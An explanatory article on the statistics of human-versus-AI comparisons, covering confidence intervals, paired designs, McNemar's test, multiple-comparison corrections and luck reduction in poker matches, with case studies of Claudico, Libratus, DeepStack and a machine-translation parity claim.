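# Statistical power and paired designs for deciding whether a model has surpassed humans

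## What has to be shown before a model can be said to exceed humans

Claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) model outperforms people at some task usually rest on a comparison of two scores. Researchers give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and give all or part of it to a group of people, whose measured performance is the human baseline. If the model scores higher, the researchers or the company behind the model may announce "superhuman" performance. But both scores come from samples. The benchmark contains only a few of the possible questions, the group includes only a few of the people who could have taken the test, and most current models give varying answers to the same question. Statistical methods can estimate how large a gap these sources of variation could produce by chance alone.

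These methods are unnecessary for some tasks. The best chess players have ratings a little above 2800 and the best chess programs are near 3700, so the choice of players or games hardly matters. Most disputed comparisons are closer, with a gap of a few percentage points on a few hundred questions and only a handful of human participants. Claims that models surpass humans in close comparisons have come up in poker, machine translation, medical diagnosis, persuasion, forecasting, biology and the generation of research ideas, and some have held up better than others.

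### Which people, which questions, how much better

"Humans" can mean the average person, the median expert, the best expert or the pooled answer of a group, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose every expert scores 62% on a test of true-or-false questions and a model scores 70%. The model beats each expert, but if the experts' mistakes were independent, a majority vote among nine of them would be right about 77% of the time, beating the model. Under the same assumption, the human score would be 86% if a question counted as solved when either of two experts got it right. Real experts tend to miss the same questions, so real groups gain less, but they can still outscore a model that beats each of their members.

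Researchers use several of these baselines. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and took the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. This is a demanding baseline, and possibly no single person would match it across all the tasks. Forecasting studies often use a group instead. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which each participant answered 20 questions picked at random from 200, and the researchers compared the participants' combined answers with the models' answers. Because of this variety, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to justify summarising human scores by anything other than the mean or the measure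 they used for the model.

A claim that a model exceeds humans must also define the population of questions it covers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of possible questions, so a claim about skill is a claim about that super-population. The choice of super-population can decide the outcome. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, turned a detective board game into a reasoning test and found that models did worse relative to people as the cases got longer, over a range of 1,900 to 4,000 words. With longer cases, the same models and players would presumably have produced a smaller lead for the models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that sometimes only the particular questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public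 or a famous open problem in mathematics, and then there is no wider population to define.

A claim that a model exceeds humans also has to address the size of the difference. A lead of half a point may be real but of no use to anyone. Before seeing the data, researchers have to set the smallest difference that would change a decision, because afterwards it is easy to treat whatever difference they found as important.

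Published baselines seldom supply all of this. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they built from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which shares an author with the review, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) identify the recurring faults as small samples of people who were easy to recruit, test sets that differed between people and model, and no statement of uncertainty.

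*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks, most of them for models that answer questions about images. Fifty-two reported no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants and only one gave their screen resolution. Such details can change a human baseline. Leelawat and Griffin report that players in the detective test who took longer over a case tended to score higher, although this pattern is rather uncertain with only five players.

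### Hypotheses, errors and intervals

Suppose the people, the questions and the relevant difference are settled, and one model and one person answer the same 200 questions. The model gets 140 right (70%) and the person gets 124 right (62%), so the model leads by 8 percentage points.

Researchers usually test whether they can reject a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the model and the person would score equally well over the whole population of questions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption of the analysis, were true. By convention, researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. Declaring a difference where there is none is a Type I error, and the 0.05 threshold keeps the rate of such errors at 5%. Missing a difference that exists is a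 Type II error. A study's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

A confidence interval carries more information than the verdict of a test. It is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated studies, would capture the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. To compute one, a researcher needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers on $n$ independent questions it is

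$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

That gives standard errors of 3.2 points for the model and 3.4 for the person. If we ignore for now that both answered the same questions, the squares of the two standard errors add, so the standard error of the lead is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 3.4^2}$, or about 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −1 to 17 points. The p-value is 0.09, so the lead is not significant on this analysis.

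These numbers are easy to misread. The p-value of 0.09 is calculated by assuming that model and person are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are. Similarly, the 95% attached to the interval from −1 to 17 is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true lead over many repeated studies, not the chance that this one does. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of this sort. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

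The example also shows why power matters. With a standard error of 4.7 points, only about 40% of studies like this one would find a significant difference if the model's true lead were 8 points.

### Better, no worse, or the same

Given a p-value of 0.09, it is tempting to report that the model performs "on par" with the person. This confuses separate claims. A superiority claim is that the model is better than the human baseline. A parity claim is that the two differ by less than a margin, the largest difference that would still count as no difference for the decision at hand. Between them sits the non-inferiority claim, that the model is no worse than the baseline by more than the margin, which leaves open how much better it might be. With a margin of 5 points, the interval from −1 to 17 supports only one of the claims:

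| Claim about the model | Where the whole interval must lie | Met by −1 to 17? |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Above 0 | No |
| Non-inferiority | Above −5 | Yes |
| Parity | Between −5 and 5 | No |

Medical researchers have long made this distinction, because a cheaper or gentler treatment is often worth having if it works nearly as well as the standard one. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that a failed superiority test does not establish parity, because the absence of a significant difference may only reflect a lack of power. If the study had used only 50 questions, and the model had got 35 right and the person 31, the percentages would be the same as in the larger study, but the confidence interval for the difference would run from −10.5 to 26.5 percentage points and the p-value would rise to about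 0.4. Anyone who took non-significance as evidence of parity would have to count this less precise result as stronger evidence than the larger study's.

*Through the looking glass* notes that only an infinite sample could show exact equality, so investigators choose a margin and check that the confidence interval (typically 90% in parity trials) falls wholly inside it. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance, and 67% claimed equivalence after a non-significant test for superiority.

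Two of Axelsson's other warnings carry over to models fairly directly. The first is that careless execution tends to hide real differences, which hurts investigators who hope to show superiority and helps those who hope to show parity. Ambiguous questions and erratic grading could have the same effect in a benchmark by narrowing the gap between good and mediocre scores. The second is that if treatment B is within the margin of A, and C is within the margin of B, C may still fall outside the margin of A. A developer who showed once that a model matched doctors, and then tested each later model only against the one before, would run the same risk.

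Superiority and parity can also both hold. A very large study might show that a model's lead is between 0.3 and 1.7 points, which is above zero and well inside a parity margin of 5. The model would then be better than the baseline, but by too little to matter.

### Comparing on the same questions

The interval from −1 to 17 does not account for the fact that the model and the person answered the same questions. Wang uses exams to illustrate why this matters. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the 10-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

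A paired design takes the difference question by question. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $B_i$ be the same for the person. The lead is the average of the differences $A_i - B_i$. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = E\big[\big((A-\mu_A) - (B-\mu_B)\big)^2\big],$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the true scores. Multiplying out the square gives

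$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when the two sides tend to succeed on the same questions. An unpaired analysis leaves it out. Dividing the variance by the number of questions and taking the square root yields the paired standard error:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}}.$$

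Miller derives this for two models and calls the reduction in variance "free" because it requires no additional questions. The variance falls only to the extent that the same questions are easy or hard for both models.

To apply the formula one needs to know how the answers line up. Suppose they fall out as follows:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 108 | 32 |
| **Model wrong** | 16 | 44 |

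Both were right on the same 54% of the questions. If their successes were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.70 × 0.62, or 43.4%. The covariance is the difference between these shares, 0.106. The separate variances are 0.210 and 0.236, so the variance of the difference is 0.210 + 0.236 − 2 × 0.106, or about 0.234. Over 200 questions, the standard error is 3.4 points, down from 4.7 without pairing, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15. An unpaired comparison would have needed roughly 380 questions per side for the same precision. The power to detect a true lead of 8 points rises from about 40% to about 65%, still short of the usual target.

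For right-or-wrong answers there is an even simpler calculation, McNemar's test. The 108 questions that both got right and the 44 that both got wrong do nothing to separate the two sides. Only the 48 discordant items do, the ones that one side got right and the other got wrong. If model and person were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

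$$z = \frac{n_{\text{model only}} - n_{\text{person only}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{model only}} + n_{\text{person only}}}} = \frac{32-16}{\sqrt{48}} \approx 2.3,$$

and the p-value is about 0.02. The lead is now significant, with no change in either score.

The two headline percentages therefore do not determine whether the difference is significant. Scores of 140 (70%) and 124 (62%) could have come from 16 questions that only the model got right and none that only the person did, which gives a $z$ of 4. They could also have come from 76 and 60 such questions, which gives a $z$ of 1.4 and is not significant. Error bars around each score do not help much either. In the example, they run from 64% to 76% for the model and from 55% to 69% for the person, so they overlap even though the paired difference is significant. Greenland and colleagues list the belief that overlapping intervals rule out a significant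 difference as a misreading.

When few items are discordant, the choice of test version can change the conclusion. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children became hyper-responsive and one stopped being so. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the "exact" version, which treats each discordant pair as a coin toss instead of using a bell-curve approximation, gives 0.070. The exact version is too cautious, with a Type I error rate barely above 3% over a wide range of scenarios, even with 100 pairs. The paper recommends a compromise, the mid-p test, which stayed within the 5% limit in all 9,595 scenarios tested. In the 200-question example, the exact p-value is 0.029 and the mid-p value is 0.021, so both support the same conclusion.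 Checking is still worthwhile because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the standard intervals tend to be much too narrow on small benchmarks, and recommends them only for tests with more than a few hundred questions.

How much pairing helps depends on how similarly the two sides perform across questions. Wang found that similar models do well and badly on similar questions, but people and models may well agree less. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that human and model errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty, but the size of the benefit has to be estimated from the answers themselves. Analysts therefore need question-by-question results for both sides, not just two published averages.

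### Questions that belong together

All of these formulas treat the 200 questions as independent draws, but many benchmarks violate that assumption. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may repeat one problem in several languages. Someone who misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of its questions, so the ten questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

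A clustered standard error corrects for questions that come in related groups. For every two questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies their scores' deviations from the average and adds the products to the variance. These products cancel if the scores are unrelated, but are mostly positive if the scores rise and fall together, which increases the standard error. In results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test, by 1.9 on a multilingual mathematics test and by 3 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

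Those figures are for the score of a single model. In a paired comparison, the analyst applies the same correction to the differences. Subtraction removes part of the problem, because the difficulty of a passage that is hard for both sides cancels out, but passages that happen to suit one side remain a problem. If the 200 questions came in groups and the paired standard error rose by only a fifth, the interval for the 8-point lead would include zero again.

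### Many comparisons at once

A threshold of 0.05 limits the Type I error rate of a single test. Researchers usually try several models, benchmarks and scoring methods, and each additional test adds another chance of a Type I error. The probability of at least one such error across a set of tests is the family-wise error rate. For ten independent tests of true null hypotheses, it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The rate is somewhat lower when the tests share data. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. At least one of the six tests was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent.

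The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which brought the rate in that simulation down to about 4%, but it also reduces power. A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Its standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05 \times i/m$. It finds the largest p-value at or below its limit, then declares that result and all those ranked before it significant. Suppose researchers compared three models with the person and obtained p-values of 0.021, 0.030 and 0.040. Bonferroni sets a threshold of 0.017, so none of the models passes. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all three pass because the largest value, 0.040, is below its limit of 0.050. The right method depends on how much harm a single false claim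 would do. Bonferroni seems the better choice for a headline claim that one named model has overtaken doctors.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied such a correction, covering all 36 possible pairs, to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two models. The analysis was unpaired because only total scores were public, and question-by-question data might have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

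A correction for multiple comparisons has to count the unreported ones too. The p-value of 0.02 in the 200-question example holds if the researchers planned a single comparison. If they had tried three models and published only the one that came out ahead, 0.02 would miss the Bonferroni threshold, and readers would have no way of knowing.

### Three sources of chance

The result of a comparison can vary with the questions asked, the people tested and the model's runs. Leelawat and Griffin estimated all three sources of variation for the detective test, which is unusual. They had 37 questions, five human players and five complete runs of each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. They estimated a bell curve of human ability from the five players' scores and placed each model on it as a percentile. Then they repeatedly resampled the questions, the players or the runs at random to see how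 much the percentile changed.

| What varied | GPT-5 (estimate: 98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53rd percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| All together | 86–100 | 0–91 |

The result for GPT-5 holds up reasonably well if one accepts a bell curve fitted to five people. GPT-4.1's placing as an "average human" is almost uninformative because the combined interval covers nine tenths of the scale. Most of that width comes from the small number of players.

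Variation between repeated runs is the easiest of the three sources to reduce. A researcher can put each question to the model several times and average the scores. The extra answers do not count as extra questions, because answers to one question form a group, as questions about one passage do. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study has 80% power to detect. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions and plausible variances, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. That calculation compares two models and averages the answers of both. People cannot take a test afresh ten times because, as Wang remarks, they cannot forget their earlier thoughts. If only the model's answers are averaged, and the person's single answers vary as much as a model's would, the same formula gives a minimum detectable difference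 of 10.8 points.

Uncertainty about human performance shrinks only when more people are tested. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how readers revise their beliefs about what story characters think, handles its test items carefully. It compares people with 18 models on more than 2,300 shared items, resamples whole stories to account for items that belong to the same story, and corrects for 36 comparisons. But the paper states that its intervals apply only to the three human evaluations it collected, not to a broader population.

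The 200-question example is even more limited. Its interval of 1 to 15 points reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions. Any randomness in the model's answers is mixed into the variation between questions, and a single run cannot separate the two. The interval also does not account for a change of prompt. Only one person was tested, and another person from the same profession might have scored 55% or 75%, which would have changed the model's 8-point lead to a 15-point lead or a 5-point deficit. Asking the first person more questions would not show how much people in that profession differ.

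## Poker: removing luck by dealing the same cards twice

Poker involves far more luck than chess, and a weaker player can stay ahead for thousands of hands. Programs and professionals played a series of matches between 2007 and 2017, and by the end the best programs were winning. These matches are the clearest example of pairing because the organisers could decide which cards each side received.

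The most disputed matches were in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two hidden cards, share up to five face-up cards, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. Both sides began every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 times the "big blind", a forced bet of 100 chips. A player could lose 200 big blinds on one hand, but professionals consider an average win of 5 big blinds per 100 hands sizable, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

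### Two people, one deal

In duplicate dealing, two people play the same deals against the program from opposite seats. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example. One person holds a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000, which looks like good play. The partner, holding the kings against the program's aces, loses $10,000. Together the humans are down $5,000, so the program seems to have played the deal better.

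When two programs compete, they can play each deal twice, swapping seats the second time. The Annual Computer Poker Competition did this, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). People would remember the cards, so a human side needs two players. In the 2015 match described below, the organisers also isolated one player of each pair so that partners could not compare cards, as Walters and Watts (2015) explain in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*.

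An earlier contest shows how much luck this can remove. In 2008 a program called Polaris played pairs of professionals at a simpler form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In one match, according to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*, one partner won 251,500 chips and the other lost 307,500. Either total alone would have suggested a one-sided match, but together the partners lost only 56,000. Across the seven matches listed there, the combined results were typically three to four times smaller than they would have been if the partners' results had been unrelated. Seven matches give only a rough figure, but the reduction is clear. The partners' results have a negative covariance, so adding them removes luck, just as subtracting scores on shared questions does.

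The Polaris organisers also fixed a margin in advance, counting any difference of up to 25,000 chips as a draw. The humans won one match by 25,500. Such a rule can decide who gets the point, but a draw under it doesn't show that the two sides were equally good. The combined results were typically about 64,000 chips from zero, so any one of them could easily land inside or outside the margin by luck.

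### A "tie" in 2015 and a victory in 2017

In 2015, four leading professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead of Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, after 80,000 hands. The organisers' announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie". Two years later Libratus, a more advanced program from the same university, beat four professionals by 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands. Tuomas Sandholm, who led both projects, said that the best AI had now surpassed the best humans at strategic reasoning with incomplete information (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*).

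To compare the two verdicts, we need the standard deviation of a single hand, which we can calculate from the published significance levels. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, reports that the 2015 result was significant at the 90% confidence level but not at 95%, which implies a standard deviation between 13 and 16 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* gives a p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus, which implies about 14. The table uses an assumed value of 14 for both matches.

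| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Side in the lead | Humans | Program |
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Lead, in big blinds per 100 hands | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Standard error | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 95% interval | −0.5 to 18.9 | 6.8 to 22.6 |
| p-value | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Minimum detectable difference (80% power) | 13.9 | 11.3 |

Most of the contrast between the two matches comes from the size of the lead. If Libratus had kept up its rate for only 80,000 hands, the p-value would still have been about 0.003. But calling the Claudico match a tie depended heavily on the sample size and the threshold. At the same rate over 120,000 hands, the humans' lead would have had a p-value of about 0.02, and the organisers would presumably have declared a human victory. A 90% threshold would have produced the same verdict with no extra hands, as would a one-sided test of whether the humans were better,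 which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

The 2015 match was also too short. It had 80% power only for a lead of about 14 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly three times what professionals consider sizable. For a true lead of 5, its power was about 17%, and reaching 80% would have taken roughly 615,000 hands. The organisers learned from this, and for the Libratus match the professionals agreed to play more days and two hands at once to improve the chance of a significant result, as Spice (2017) reports in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*.

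### The argument over the word "tie"

Doug Polk, one of the four professionals who played in 2015, wrote "I wouldn't say that's a tie", according to Crowe (2015) in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), he doubted that the programmers would have called it a tie if Claudico had held the same lead, and noted that the humans had won on nine of 13 full days. Press reports also disagreed. Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported a "statistical draw", while Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* gave the humans the win in its headline. Even Ganzfried called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans".

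Neither side's supporting argument was very good. Winning nine days out of 13 is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The chip total is stronger evidence because it also reflects how much each side won. Crowe also reports Sandholm's argument that the humans' lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in chips bet during the match. That percentage is irrelevant to statistical significance, which depends on how widely results vary from hand to hand. If the players in 2017 bet about as much per hand, Libratus's lead was also less than 1% of the total bet.

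The interval from −0.5 to 18.9 does not support parity with a margin of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, because most of it lies above 5. It supports non-inferiority for the humans and comes close to supporting superiority. "Inconclusive, and leaning towards the humans" would have been an accurate summary, and is roughly what Polk said. Calling the match a "tie" suggests that it showed the two sides to be equally good.

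### Looking at the score halfway

If the organisers had stopped the match early, they could have reported a statistically significant human victory. After 42,100 hands the professionals led by 626,892 chips, and *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reported that a lead of around 600,000 counted as statistically significant. With the assumed standard deviation, the p-value was then about 0.03. The humans were winning 14.9 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly the same rate at which Libratus later won. Over the remaining 37,900 hands they won only 2.8 per 100, and their overall lead was no longer significant.

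The drop of 12.1 big blinds per 100 hands between the halves has a standard error of 9.9 (p ≈ 0.22), so chance is enough to explain it. Sandholm thought that Claudico had played better in the second half, according to *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), and it may have, since the team kept recalculating its strategy and tried different software modules during the match.

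Testing the score repeatedly during a match inflates the Type I error rate, because the lead fluctuates by chance and each test is another opportunity for it to cross the significance threshold. Suppose two players are equally good and the score is tested at the 0.05 level halfway through and again at the end. The chance of at least one false verdict is about 8%. With a test after each of 13 equal days of play, it is about 21%. It would be 49% if the 13 tests were independent, but successive totals share most of their hands. Someone who stops at the first significant result will also tend to overestimate the lead, because they are more likely to stop when luck has enlarged it.

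The organisers avoided this by fixing the number of hands in advance and playing all of them, even though daily scores were public. Formal methods for repeated testing allow early stopping by using a stricter threshold at each look.

### Subtracting the luck

Duplicate dealing leaves much of the luck in place. Partners with the same cards may bet differently, and if one folds while the other bets everything, the luck of the remaining cards no longer cancels out. Good players also bluff at random moments, some of which turn out to be bad ones. In *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em*, Sandholm worried that a program might surpass people without anyone being able to tell, since 80,000 hands were already close to the most people could play in two weeks.

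*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) solves much of this problem by calculation. The method needs a value function, a rule for estimating how many chips a position is worth on average. At each chance event, it compares the estimated value of what happened with the average estimated value of everything that could have happened, and subtracts the difference from the result.

Suppose one card is still to come. A good card, with a probability of one quarter, would make the program's position worth 200 chips, and any other card would make it worth −40. The average value before the card is 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 40 = 20 chips. The correction for luck is this average minus the position's value after the card, which is 20 − 200 = −180 if the good card arrives and 20 + 40 = +60 otherwise. If the program wins 220 chips after the good card, its adjusted result is 220 − 180 = 40. If it loses 50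 after any other card, its adjusted result is −50 + 60 = 10. The correction reduces the difference between the two results from 270 chips to 30.

These corrections do not favour either side, because their average is 0.25 × (−180) + 0.75 × 60 = 0. That holds even if the value function is wrong. If the good card were really worth 100 chips, the correction would remove less luck, but its average would still be zero as long as the probabilities were right. In general, if $u_t$ is the estimated value after chance event $t$ and $a_t$ is what actually happened,

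$$\text{adjusted result} = \text{chips won} + \sum_t \big(E[u_t] - u_t(a_t)\big),$$

and every term in the sum has an expected value of zero. The adjusted result is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many hands it averages out to the true win rate. The value function does have to be fixed in advance, since an analyst who tried several and kept the most flattering would bring the bias back.

AIVAT extends this correction in two ways. It treats the program's own decisions as chance events, because the evaluators know the probability with which the program chooses each action. It also replaces the chips won with an average over all the hidden hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each one the same way. This is valid because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever hand the program held. AIVAT does not correct for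 the human's decisions, because nobody knows their probabilities.

Correcting for the program's choices and hidden cards matters a lot in no-limit poker. In matches between programs, Burch and colleagues found that, with a crude value function, an older method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%, while AIVAT reduced it by about 69%. With the program DeepStack's own, better value function, the reduction was 85%. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an 85% reduction cuts it by a factor of $1/0.15^2$, or about 44.

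### DeepStack against each opponent

DeepStack played 33 professionals over the internet in late 2016. The researchers asked each of them for 3,000 hands, and 11 finished. After AIVAT, 3,000 hands carry about as much information as 133,000 unadjusted ones, more than the whole Libratus match. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands before adjustment and 48.6 after it. The estimate hardly moved, but the 95% interval narrowed from ±22 to ±4. (Those rounded intervals imply a reduction nearer 82% than 85%.)

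The adjustment changed the results for individual players much more. On raw chips, DeepStack's lead was significant against only four of the 11 who finished, and three of the 11 had won chips from it. After adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, and significantly ahead of ten. Eight of those ten leads remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 comparisons, and all ten do under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. DeepStack's estimated lead over the best performer was 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with an interval from about −5 to 19.

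In a smaller experiment, DeepStack played 28 matches in which the players kept their chips from hand to hand until one had none left. It won 14 and lost 14. The raw 95% interval for its chance of winning a match was 30% to 70%, which is consistent with the two sides being equal. The AIVAT estimate was 59%, with an interval of about 57% to 61%.

### What carries over to language models

Giving a model and a person the same questions is equivalent to duplicate dealing, but easier to arrange because neither side has an opponent and there are no seats to swap. A precaution like isolating partners is still needed, because neither side should see the answers beforehand.

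Only part of AIVAT applies to testing models on questions. For a multiple-choice question, testers with access to the model's answer probabilities can score the expected result instead of one random answer, much as AIVAT averages over the program's choices. Correcting for a lucky selection of questions is harder than correcting for lucky cards, because the probability of every card is known but the contents of an unseen super-population of questions are not. But if testers draw the questions at random from a large pool, they can estimate the difficulty of every question in the pool beforehand and subtract the effect of drawing an easy or hard set.

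The contestants also need to stay the same. Libratus's developers repaired up to three weaknesses in its strategy each night, and the professionals studied its play together. Brown and Sandholm therefore offer their confidence figures as intuition about how much luck affects the game, though they call the victory unambiguous. They are probably right, given such a large lead. Strictly, though, the result describes a program that its developers were repairing every night, and a language model updated halfway through a test would raise the same problem.

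None of these methods reduces the variation between people. DeepStack's adjusted leads over the 11 players who finished ranged from 7 to 101 big blinds per 100 hands, with an average of 39. The interval around that average is about ±4 for predicting how DeepStack would do against the same 11 people over many more hands. If they are treated as a sample of professionals in general, the interval must include the spread between them and widens to about ±23. It still excludes zero, so DeepStack's advantage over the average professional of this kind looks secure. But these players were volunteers who described themselves as professionals, and Brown and Sandholm point out that they did not specialise in the two-player game.

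Libratus faced stronger opponents, but only four of them, two of whom had also played Claudico. It beat each of them. To conclude that it had surpassed "the best humans", one has to assume that no other specialist would have done much better, and another 120,000 hands against the same four players could not have tested that assumption.

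## Machine translation: parity declared because no difference was found

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) announced that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The paper says a machine has achieved human parity if "there is no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give to its translations and the scores they give to human ones. The organisers of the 2015 poker match used the same inference to call the match a tie, but only after seeing the result.

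The scores came from bilingual crowd workers, using a method called direct assessment. Each worker saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers rescaled each worker's scores to correct for harsh and lenient raters. They compared nine sets of translations: three from versions of Microsoft's new system, three from older systems and three from people. Of the human sets, one was translated from scratch, one was corrected Google Translate output and one was the reference translation that came with the test.

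The best version of the new system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 points, and the human translation made from scratch averaged 68.5. The difference was not significant, so the researchers declared parity. Combo-6 was significantly better than the other two sets of human translations, and it led the reference translation by about seven points. The quality of the human translations therefore varied a great deal depending on who produced them.

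### A definition that favours small studies

A parity claim needs a margin fixed in advance, and this definition has none. As a result, the less data a study collects, the more easily the machine passes. Suppose researchers compare five sentences and the judges prefer the human version of every one. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant, so the machine has achieved "human parity" even though it lost every comparison. A huge study, by contrast, could deny parity to a machine that trails by a trivial amount. Some claims about AI forecasters in 2026 also infer parity from the lack of a significant difference.

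The choice of test also lowered the study's power. Hassan and colleagues wrote that a paired test could settle whether a system had reached parity, but they grouped the systems with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is unpaired. It ranks all the scores for two systems together and checks whether one system's scores tend to rank higher, ignoring which sentence each score belongs to. Pairing the scores by sentence would probably have made the comparison more precise, and it was possible because the workers had rated all nine translations of every sentence.

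The researchers had taken the rank-sum test from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The test makes more sense there because WMT's organisers usually have people rate a random sample of each system's output, so two systems may have only some rated sentences in common.

### Ratings are not sentences

The parity result rested on at least 1,827 assessments per system. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) re-examined the published data in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* and found that, without the repeated items used for quality control, each system had about 1,629 ratings covering only 181 distinct sentences. Each sentence had nine ratings because Microsoft had run the same evaluation three times with nearly the same workers, collecting three ratings per sentence each time.

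More ratings of a sentence give a better estimate of how good that translation is. They reveal nothing about how well the system would handle other sentences. If $n$ sentences each receive $k$ independent ratings, the variance of the average score is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between sentences and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between ratings of the same sentence. Raising $k$ shrinks only the second term. Suppose a quarter of the total variance comes from the sentences and the rest from the raters. Then nine ratings of each of 181 sentences are as precise as single ratings of about 540 different sentences, and even an unlimited number of raters could not get beyond the equivalent of about 720. Ratings from the same worker in successive rounds add less still, since that worker's misunderstandings are likely to recur.

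Treating the ratings as independent makes the standard error too small, while ignoring the pairing usually makes it too large. It is hard to say which error was bigger here, but the large number of ratings made the study look able to detect any difference that mattered.

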